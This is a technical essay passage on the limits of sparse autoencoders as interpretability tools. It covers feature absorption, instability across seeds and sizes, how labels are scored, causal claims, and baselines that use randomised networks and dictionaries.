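How often a property occurs depends in turn on the training text. A latent for something that appears mainly in chats would do little to reduce the training loss of an SAE trained on web pages. This fits DeepMind's finding that further training on chat data improved results on harmful requests. Which activations are selected also matters, even within a single collection of web text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by comparing random samples with deliberately varied ones.

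### How the encoder limits the shape of a concept

These assumptions apply to nearly all SAEs, but designs also differ among themselves. Hindupur and colleagues show how by writing several encoders in a common form. An encoder first computes a list of numbers $\mathbf{v}$, one for each latent, and then replaces it with the nearest list in some permitted set $S$:

$$\Pi_S(\mathbf{v}) = \arg\min_{\boldsymbol{\pi}\in S}\lVert \boldsymbol{\pi}-\mathbf{v}\rVert_2^2$$

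They call this operation a projection nonlinearity. For ReLU, $S$ contains every list without negative numbers. For TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents, $S$ contains only lists with at most $k$ non-zero entries.

The permitted set affects each latent's receptive field, which is the region of activation space where the latent is above zero. A ReLU latent's receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary, where $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b>0$. The same is true for JumpReLU, a variant in which a latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. Either kind of latent can pick out a concept and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK encoder, whether a latent is active depends on the values of the other latents, and its receptive field consists of pyramid-shaped regions. TopK latents can therefore separate concepts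 that differ in angle, but the encoder uses the same number of active latents for every concept, however many dimensions are needed to represent it.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the first limit on clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. A flat boundary could separate the clusters far from the centre, but not those close to it. They used the F1 score to measure how well single latents picked out a cluster. This score combines precision (how often the concept is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the concept is present), and equals 1 when both are perfect. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that it could not. TopK latents did rather badly on both, although the best one captured the separable cluster well.

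The experiment on the second limit used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK autoencoders explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed SpaDE, an SAE without these two limits. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and becomes active when the activation is close to that point compared with the other prototypes. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the plane. It also had the best single latents for parts of speech in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, and for ten classes of photograph in a vision model.

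The experimenters built the clusters to break the assumptions, so the clusters show what happens if a network's representations have these shapes. The grammar and photograph experiments are closer to real use, but their scores depend on categories that people chose, and a network may divide words or images differently. All the experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, such as "noun" and "verb", whereas many concepts overlap.

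The paper's abstract concludes that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". That seems too strong, because a concept that no single latent captures may still be recoverable from several. But people usually form hypotheses from one latent at a time, so they can easily miss a concept spread over several.

### A parent and a child

A dictionary can also mislead even when every assumption about directions and sums is true. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the direction for a parent property, such as starting with S, and $\mathbf{c}$ the direction for a child property, such as being the word "short". The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation is either $\mathbf{p}$ or $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$. The constant vector is zero.

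Dictionary A has the directions $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, which are the ones the network uses. Dictionary B has $\mathbf{p}$ and $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the second direction length 1. Both rebuild every input exactly:

| | Input $\mathbf{p}$ (parent only) | Input $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ (parent and child) |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | First latent at 1. Total 1 | Both latents at 1. Total 2 |
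| Dictionary B | First latent at 1. Total 1 | Second latent at $\sqrt{2}$. Total about 1.41 |

Reconstruction therefore gives no reason to choose between them. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the evidence fits two explanations equally well. The sparsity penalty does differ between them, because it grows with the total strength of the active latents. If a fraction $q$ of the inputs contain the child, the average total is $1+q$ for A and about $1+0.41q$ for B. Training will therefore favour B, even though the network's own directions are those of A.

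An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce B's values. It needs these two latents:

$$f_1(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{ReLU}\left((\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c})\cdot\mathbf{x}\right),\qquad f_2(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x}\right)$$

On the input $\mathbf{p}$, the first latent is 1 and the second is 0, because the directions are perpendicular. On $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, the first is $1-1=0$ and the second is $\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying the second direction by $\sqrt{2}$ gives back $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$.

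The first latent writes the parent direction but is inactive whenever the child is present, so an accurate description of when it is active would be "starts with S, unless the word is *short*". The second latent looks like a latent for one word, but half of what it writes is the parent property. Someone who interpreted both latents only by when they are active would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent the first letter of "short".

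Training can reach B from A gradually. Let the first latent use $\mathbf{p}-\delta\mathbf{c}$ in the encoder, and let the second write $\mathbf{c}+\delta\mathbf{p}$. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1 the reconstruction stays exact, and the penalty on child inputs is proportional to

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls from 2 at $\delta=0$ to about 1.62 at $\delta=0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta=1$, so each small step towards B lowers the loss. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar proof. Its penalty ignores the length of the decoder direction, so its total falls from 2 to 1.

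The result holds even when the two properties differ in strength. When two vectors point in different directions, the length of their sum is always less than the sum of their lengths. A single latent for a fixed combination therefore always incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than one latent for each part, if the dictionary has a spare latent.

### Absorption and splitting in language models

Chanin and colleagues call this effect feature absorption, because the more specific latent absorbs the general direction. They first produced it in a small simulation with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they made one feature occur only when another did, the SAE learned dictionary B for that pair and still recovered the other two.

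The effect was weaker when the data was less regular. When the parent's strength varied slightly, the parent latent still activated on inputs containing the child, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. When the child occurred without the parent in 5% of cases, the parent latent's activation fell to 0.67 on inputs containing both. The effect also appeared in an SAE that limited the number of active latents without penalizing their strength.

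Spelling is convenient for studying absorption in a real model because anyone can check which words start with S. Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B using dictionaries published by DeepMind. They trained a linear probe for each first letter and looked for the latent closest to it. One latent in an early layer seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". Instead, a latent that responded to variants of "short" was active. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the main latent's, but its activation on this word was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

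Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the probe's direction was removed from that latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model did have the information that "short" starts with S, but someone who looked only at the latent labeled "starts with S" would have missed it.

To measure how common absorption is, they took words that the probe classified correctly and counted those on which the main latents failed and one other latent represented the letter. They found such cases in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more in wider and sparser dictionaries. They chose the thresholds for this count by inspecting the data, but they excluded cases where several latents represented the letter together or the main latent was only weak, so the true rate is probably higher.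 The ablations could not detect absorption in late layers, where the model has already moved the letter information to another position. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports that a later version of the measure, in the benchmark SAEBench, avoids this problem by directly calculating how much each latent contributes to the probe.

Splitting is a milder problem. In one dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Together they cover the letter, and a researcher can easily see what they have in common. But the dictionary may no longer have a latent for the general category. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary with latents for commas, full stops and question marks,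 but none for punctuation in general, even though that may be the category that affects the model's behaviour.

Sparsity can also remove the specific categories and leave the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for this case too, although it is almost the reverse of the one above. In their model, $k$ children are present at once, and each consists of a shared parent direction plus a part of its own with squared length $\alpha^2$. The penalty is a fixed price $\lambda$ for each active latent. A latent for every child costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error, while a single parent latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is cheaper when

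$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For example, with three children and $\alpha^2=0.5$, this happens once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.75, and apple, banana and pear become "fruit". When Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data, the switch occurred close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

Their evidence from a real language model is less direct. They compared how well the dictionary's directions matched parents and children in families of related nouns, and found the predicted order in held-out families. But they developed this measure after their preregistered one turned out to depend mainly on family size.

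Whether a dictionary has one latent for "fruit" or separate latents for apples and pears depends partly on the penalty for each active latent and the number of latents available. Either result is therefore weak evidence about whether the network groups fruits together at that point in the network.

### Other seeds and other sizes

If a dictionary listed what the network represents, a second training run should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had about 32,000 latents and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights.

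Each latent in one SAE was paired with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings agreed and the similarity was at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared between the small model's SAEs, and 30% between SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B. When nine SAEs were trained on the small model, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

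Many of the unshared latents looked like good findings. One was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.72 over all latents. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of about 0.1 and a label about characters inside longer words. Shared latents had better labels on average, but a latent with a good label may still be missing from another SAE.

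The overlap fell as the dictionaries grew, and it rose with longer training. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Absorption does not seem to be the main cause, because Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in these SAEs. However, they caution that the available measure was designed for a different part of the network.

Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that SAEs can reconstruct similarly well while their latents differ. They compared SAEs trained on small samples with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was often close to the reference with a tenth of the data or less. But for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. They also proved that two runs will come to agree as the data grow if the best solution is unique and training finds it.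 More data cannot resolve the disagreement if several different dictionaries are equally good.

Unstable latents may still reflect something stable. Ghosh and colleagues cite two findings of this kind. Lan and colleagues found that dictionaries cover similar spaces even when they come from different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents which change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie together in small subspaces that do reappear. Different dictionaries may therefore cover the same subspace but divide it along different axes. Hypotheses about the subspace could then still hold, but a hypothesis about one latent in it would be partly about the seed.

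In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger dictionaries approach a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary had missed, while one that worsened it carried information the smaller dictionary already had in another form. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

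Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one at once, because a larger dictionary can be sparser if it gives combinations of features their own latents. For example, a dictionary can describe objects of three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for each object. With nine latents, it can have one for every combination, such as "blue square", and only one is active at a time. As in the parent and child example, this reduces the total activation, here from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$. However, the nine-latent dictionary has no latent for "blue" alone.

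Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of an existing one. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts with labels such as scientists, famous people, German, and words that start with a capital E. When a language model was given the labels of a latent's parts, it picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

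The experiment shows that many latents can be divided, but not that the parts are units the network uses. The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions. Like any SAE, it is also trained to find sparse sums, so it would describe the Einstein latent as a sum whether or not the network builds it that way. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether ultimate units exist, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) addresses that question.

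### The label as a second filter

A latent is only a direction and a pattern of activity until someone describes it in words. The description makes it a hypothesis that people can discuss, and this step narrows the list of hypotheses again.

As with the bridge latent, the words for a label usually come from the texts with the strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues, for example, drew their illustrations from the top 20. For the parent latent in dictionary B, all of these texts would contain words that start with S. The label "starts with S" would fit them all, and a reader would have no reason to add the exception for "short", because the latent does not activate on that word and it never appears among the examples. Chanin and colleagues warn that relying on the strongest examples may be misleading.

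Scoring the label may not reveal the exception either. Paulo and Belrose checked each label against 100 passages where the latent was active and 100 where it was not. This can expose a label that is too broad, but a single exceptional word will seldom appear in 100 passages that weren't chosen to include it. Chanin and colleagues found their exceptions because they already knew which words to check.

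Labels can score well on average even when the dictionary is worse. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on deliberately varied activations with SAEs trained on random samples of the same size. The varied activations produced higher label scores in 79% of comparisons, but the reconstructions were less faithful to the model. *AbsTopK* leaves automated label scoring out of its evaluation because of doubts about its reliability.

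Labels also depend on the concepts people already have. Peng and colleagues define an interpretable latent as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. If a network uses a category that nobody has named, the labeller can write a long description or choose the nearest familiar word. The Supreme Court label shows that language models can write narrow descriptions. "Starts with S, unless the word is *short*" is also easy to write, but it looks like a mistake, and most people would simplify it to "starts with S". A labeller would probably change "schmarmful intent", the invented category from the debate about DeepMind's probes, to "harmful intent" in the same way.

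A latent that is hard to describe gets a low score. In the dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose examined, a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Some of the latents with low scores may be meaningless, and others may represent something unfamiliar. A researcher who considers only well-labelled latents will never find out which are which, and could miss the unfamiliar categories that people hope to discover with SAEs.

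### What better training could change

Absorption may be preventable. Dictionary B works only because the parent latent uses $\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c}$ in the encoder and $\mathbf{p}$ in the decoder. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) mentions in passing that weight tying, which forces the two directions to be the same, can prevent this. With tied weights and no thresholds, the parent latent has the value 1 on both kinds of input. Another approach, the Matryoshka SAE, trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so the innermost latents have to capture the most general directions. Ghosh and colleagues found that collecting more data did not systematically reduce absorption.

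Other limits also depend on how the dictionary is designed and trained. Researchers can add chat transcripts or computer code to the training text, and longer training increases the overlap between dictionaries trained from different seeds. Some designs let the number of active latents vary between inputs, and *AbsTopK* addresses the restriction to positive values. SpaDE replaces the assumption of flat boundaries with the assumption that concepts differ in their distance from a prototype, which may be wrong in other cases.

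More data of the same kind will not show how finely the network divides things. For example, six latents for three colours and three shapes can rebuild the same activations as nine latents for their combinations, both without error. A rule for choosing between the two sets, such as preferring fewer active latents, is a preference about descriptions, and is evidence about the network only if there is an independent reason to think the network's own representations follow the same rule. Leask and colleagues recommend training dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

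Using several dictionaries gives a researcher more hypotheses, but each one is still about a single latent. No single latent in any of the dictionaries shows that the seven days of the week lie on a circle, that heat and cold lie on one scale, or that the network combines any colour with any shape by the same rule. A person has to notice such a pattern across many latents, as Engels and colleagues did with the days of the week.

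## How the dictionary's terms carry over into the tests

Defenders of SAEs can accept that a dictionary offers a limited and partly arbitrary list of hypotheses, as long as testing removes the bad ones. But the usual tests use the dictionary again. Templeton and colleagues scored the bridge label by where the latent was active, then intervened along the latent's own direction. If a test is built on one of the dictionary's assumptions, its results can't contradict that assumption. This is inherited framing, and how much harm it does depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

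### Four claims about a latent

Someone who gives a latent the label "starts with S" might be making any of these claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The label fits the texts that people have looked at.
2. The label predicts where the latent will be active in new texts.
3. Changing the latent changes the network's output.
4. The network itself computes with this unit.

A label can fit old texts and predict a latent's activity in new ones even if the network doesn't use the latent, because both claims are checked only against the encoder's output. An intervention gives information about the network, but only about how it responds to a deliberate change. The claim about computation concerns what the network does without intervention, and it must be true for the latent to count as a feature.

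In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder": association, intervention and counterfactual. Their main example is a model that refuses some requests. If a researcher can predict refusals from the activations at one layer, this association shows that refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not cause refusals, since an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusals. If an intervention that overwrites the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim an effect on the tested prompts, but not yet that this is the only mechanism or that it will work against new jailbreaks. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as whether the model would have refused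 a particular harmful request if one activation had been different.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, because one has to know what else to hold fixed. This seems too strict for claims about activations. A network's computation is deterministic given its input, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what happens. But their concern is fair for claims such as "the model would have failed without the property of starting with S", because a researcher must first decide which change to the activation removes that property and nothing else.

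Their table of methods puts SAEs on the lowest rung. Researchers want the latents to correspond to a unique set of concepts, but training only shows that the dictionary can reconstruct the training activations sparsely and with little error. Automatic labels are on the same rung. A good score shows that the description separates texts where the latent is active from texts where it isn't, but it doesn't show whether the latent has any causal role.

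Even evidence from the right rung of the ladder may still fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet separates them. Similarly, the available tests limit which hypotheses about a network a researcher can tell apart.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the wording of each claim with the method behind it. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method supports. They counted words like "encodes" as counterfactual, although many researchers use them loosely to mean that information can be decoded. When they treated the most conventional phrases as harmless, the figure fell to 47%. These numbers are rough because language models classified the claims, and their labels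 agreed only moderately. The numbers measure how a reader could interpret the claims, not whether the findings are correct.

### Measuring the latent

The parent and child example is useful here because the right answer is known. The network stores the parent property (starting with S) along the direction $\mathbf{p}$ and the child property (being the word "short") along $\mathbf{c}$. Training favours a dictionary with a parent latent, which writes $\mathbf{p}$ but stays at zero on child inputs, and a child latent, which is active only on child inputs and writes $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$. Suppose now that the next step of the network needs to know whether a word starts with S, and reads this from the strength of $\mathbf{p}$:

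$$r(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

This readout is 1 on both $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, so the network treats "short" like any other word that starts with S. We take the activation to be zero for words with neither property.

The accurate label for the parent latent, "starts with S, except for the word *short*", predicts its activity perfectly, and "is the word *short*" does the same for the child latent, so both labels would receive the highest possible score. But the exception for *short* is in the encoder, not in any unit of the network.

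The test could not have revealed this, because it measured only how well the label agreed with the latent's activity. If the score had been poor, the researcher would have rewritten the label or given up on the latent as uninterpretable, with no reason to doubt that the dictionary had divided the activation correctly. To find the mistake, the researcher has to measure something that the encoder did not compute, such as the readout, which is 1 on child inputs while the parent latent is 0.

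That comparison counts against one latent. It would be evidence against the dictionary's whole ontology of separate, additive directions if the network treated two inputs differently even though every latent had the same value on both. For example, a dictionary with separate latents for colours and shapes would give the same values for a blue square next to a red circle as for a red square next to a blue circle. If the network can still identify the square's colour, it must represent the difference in some way that the dictionary leaves out. Scoring the labels would never show this, because all four (blue, red, square and circle) are correct for both scenes.

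### Choosing the examples

Researchers usually choose the test texts by the latent's activity as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure, in which a language model is given the label and tries to distinguish 50 texts that activate the latent from 50 random texts that do not. The score is the share of correct answers.

If the parent latent has the simpler label "starts with S", the label will be wrong only on the word "short". Suppose "short" makes up one in a thousand of the inactive cases. Fifty random inactive cases will then include it only about 5% of the time, and when they do, the score will usually drop by one percentage point. The label would look nearly perfect either way. If the researcher instead took words that start with S from an English dictionary and checked the latent on each, the exception would be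 obvious.

The choice of contrasting examples can also decide which concept the label names. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a latent that seems to represent honesty. If the honest texts in the sample are also the formal ones, "honesty" and "formality" will predict the latent equally well. They conclude that a label belongs to a latent together with the examples used to test it. Adding casual honest texts and formal dishonest texts might show that "formality" was the better label.

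Even then, the researcher would only have replaced one label with another. To test the assumption that each latent stands for a separate property, the sample has to vary in some other way. For example, the texts that most strongly activate each day-of-the-week latent contain the name of one day, which suggests seven unrelated concepts. To see that the days form a circle, a researcher would have to compare the activations for all seven names.

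### Changing the latent

Interventions might be expected to correct these mistakes, since they show what the network does. The following table gives the results of several changes to the child input, $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$:

| Change | Activation afterwards | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ | 1 |
| Ablate the parent latent | $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ | 1 |
| Ablate the child latent | $\mathbf{0}$ | 0 |
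| Remove the $\mathbf{p}$ component | $\mathbf{c}$ | 0 |
| Remove the $\mathbf{c}$ component | $\mathbf{p}$ | 1 |

Ablating the parent latent has no effect, because the latent is already at zero. A researcher who trusted the labels would wrongly conclude that the network does not use the fact that "short" starts with S when it processes the word. Ablating the child latent subtracts $\sqrt{2}\times(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}=\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, which is the whole activation, so the readout falls to 0. The researcher would then conclude, also wrongly, that the network depends on recognising the word "short".

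The last two rows change the activation without using any latent. Subtracting $(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{p}$ from $\mathbf{x}$ removes the $\mathbf{p}$ component and takes the readout from 1 to 0, so the parent property matters on this input. Removing the $\mathbf{c}$ component leaves the readout at 1, so the child property doesn't matter here. Ablating the child latent gave a misleading result because it removed both components, while its label covered only one of them.

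Further tests with the same latents would make the mistake more convincing. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing whether a component is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and the child latent appears to pass both tests. Ablating it removes the readout on "short". Setting it to $\sqrt{2}$ on a word with neither property changes the activation to $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ and raises the readout from 0 to 1. Steering the parent latent might make a researcher suspicious, because setting it to 1 on the child input raises the readout to 2, even though ablating the parent latent had no effect. But the researcher could easily explain this by saying that the network can use the parent property on "short" but normally doesn't need to.

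Removing $\mathbf{p}$ requires knowing what it is. In this example, a linear probe trained to give 1 for words that start with S and 0 for other words would recover $\mathbf{p}$ exactly. Chanin and colleagues used a probe this way when they studied the latent for "short" in Gemma 2 2B. An even simpler check is to change the text. Replacing "short" with "small" changes the input to $\mathbf{p}$, and the readout is still 1, so the readout can't depend on the word being "short".

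A latent intervention uses the latent's direction and a size that the encoder computed or the researcher chose. It produces a real change in the network, but researchers describe that change using the latent's label. Here the network does use separate, additive directions, so the dictionary's general assumptions are correct and only its choice of directions is wrong. To test the assumptions themselves, a researcher could subtract the contributions of all the latents at once, leaving only what the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If the network still behaved as before, and could not have got the information from another layer or position, the behaviour would have to depend on something the dictionary does not express.

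### Scores that random networks can match

Researchers usually combine many such results into one number for a whole dictionary, such as the average label score or the share of variance explained. They compare this number with a simple baseline, such as guessing. A score above the baseline doesn't prove that the dictionary has found structure in the network, because some of the structure may come from the text. In that case, the labels would score well even if the network had learned nothing.

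Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each trained model and on three randomised versions of it. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was similar but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the computation. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token's embedding, so the same token never had the same vector twice.

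For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had a language model label them. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the marked tokens activated the latent. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. The randomised networks' reconstruction measures were also often closer to the trained network's than to the control's. In the smallest models, though, the randomised networks had lower label scores than the trained ones.

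The control makes it easier to see what the score depends on. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, and a latent can learn to respond to that vector. The label "the word *short*" would then be correct, even in a network that has never learned anything about English. Heap and colleagues allow that an SAE may be faithfully describing the little that a random network does, which is to preserve structure in its input. Simple algebra shows how this can happen. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, $\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$, then multiplying it by a matrix of random weights gives

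$$\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z})=(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but the list $\mathbf{z}$ of what is present is the same, so it is just as sparse. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which of the two effects matters more in language models.

The labels in a random network can therefore be true, but it is a mistake to treat their score as evidence that the network learned to compute something. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased from layer to layer, while in random ones the latents mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. The average label score did not reflect this clear difference.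 Earlier studies had also found clear gaps between trained and random networks, in one-layer language models and in models that play chess. A good label score is weaker evidence than it seems, but how much weaker depends on the network and the data.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They trained three versions of the SAE on the same activations from Gemma 2 2B. The "frozen decoder" kept its random initial directions and learned only when to use them. The "frozen encoder" kept the random directions that determine where each latent is active, and learned the thresholds and the decoder directions. The "soft-frozen decoder" could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

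The abstract's claim that these baselines match fully trained SAEs is mostly true of the soft-frozen one. At one sparsity level, a trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance and its soft-frozen version 79%, compared with 58% for the frozen decoder and 60% for the frozen encoder. The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests, because training can change its directions substantially. A direction of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a completely new direction, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. That is a large component in a space of over two thousand dimensions, where unrelated directions are almost perpendicular.

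Some scores did not clearly separate even the fully frozen versions from trained SAEs. One test used the single latent that best identified a concept, such as a language or a news topic. In one comparison, the trained SAE and the frozen-decoder version both reached 70% accuracy, and the frozen-encoder version reached 65%, while guessing would give 50%. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. A latent can therefore detect a concept well even if its direction was not learned from the network.

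The intervention results are more surprising. The test, RAVEL, starts with a fact, such as that Paris is in France. It trains a mask to choose which latents to copy from the activation for "Tokyo" into the one for "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the one fact and preserving the others. Trained SAEs of one design scored between 0.72 and 0.74 at most sparsity levels, the frozen decoder between 0.57 and 0.62, and the frozen encoder 0.63. The soft-frozen version reached 0.78.

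The trained dictionary did better than the fully frozen ones, so learning its directions helped. But latents with random directions also produced many successful edits. The mask can combine many of them, and their sum may have the right effect even if none corresponds to anything in the network. A successful edit is then evidence about the selected latents as a group, but only weak evidence for the label of any one of them.

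Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each SAE had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK found almost every one, while the other three found almost none and still explained about 67% of the variance. The activations really were sparse sums of directions, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well but learn the wrong directions even when the dictionary's ontology is right. However, the directions occurred independently, which is unlikely in a real network.

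### Testing against randomised computation

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made no allowance for the number of places it had examined. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the name for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, as with labels in random networks. It distinguishes four types of failure:

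- In estimation error, the result depends on accidents such as the random seed or the sample of texts, or on having made many comparisons.
- In misspecification, even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. This could happen if a network used curved representations and the researcher considered only separate directions.
- In non-identifiability, incompatible explanations fit equally well.
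- In a mismatch between measurement and claim, the researcher measures one thing and reports another, such as using a label score as evidence about what the network computes.

To address the mismatch, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing each result with results from randomised networks. The researcher first chooses a score, $T$, and obtains $T_{\text{obs}}$ by applying the method to the trained network. The next step is to apply the same method to $N$ networks with the same architecture and random weights, which gives the scores $T_1,\ldots,T_N$. The p-value, which estimates how often random computation would do at least as well, is then

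$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+\text{number of }T_b\text{ with }T_b\geq T_{\text{obs}}}{N+1}$$

If none of 20 random networks scores as high as the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 random networks, it can be as low as 1/101. Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen level, however few random networks the researcher uses.

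The paper demonstrates the test on probes. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The test measures how much the trained layers add, so a layer can fail and still contain the information, much of which is already present in the embeddings and survives random processing. In a third experiment, with Pythia 160M, the embeddings of place names already predicted latitude and longitude fairly well. Random layers made the prediction worse, while trained layers slightly improved it, and the last trained layers were clearly better than their random counterparts.

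A similar test for a dictionary would take more computing, because each random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each of theirs, so 20 comparisons of that size would take ten days. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests alternatives that take less computing, but one of them, randomly rotating all the activations at a layer, could never show a difference in label scores. An SAE's loss depends only on lengths and angles, which a rotation preserves, so rotating the dictionary along with the activations would give an SAE with the same loss, and every latent's activity and label score would be unchanged. Random weights would show a difference if the trained layers had added something that the score measures.

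*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, which fits the defence of SAEs as a source of suggestions. A researcher may look through latents without a random baseline, but needs one when presenting a label score as support for a claim about the network.

Passing the test would not correct the mistake about "short". The network in that example has learned something, and its latents could easily score higher than those from a random network. The mistake is a case of non-identifiability, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers the deeper problem. The paper defines an interpretability task by the questions an explanation must answer, the explanations allowed, and the measure of error. A task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the smallest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore,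 such as the order of the latents.

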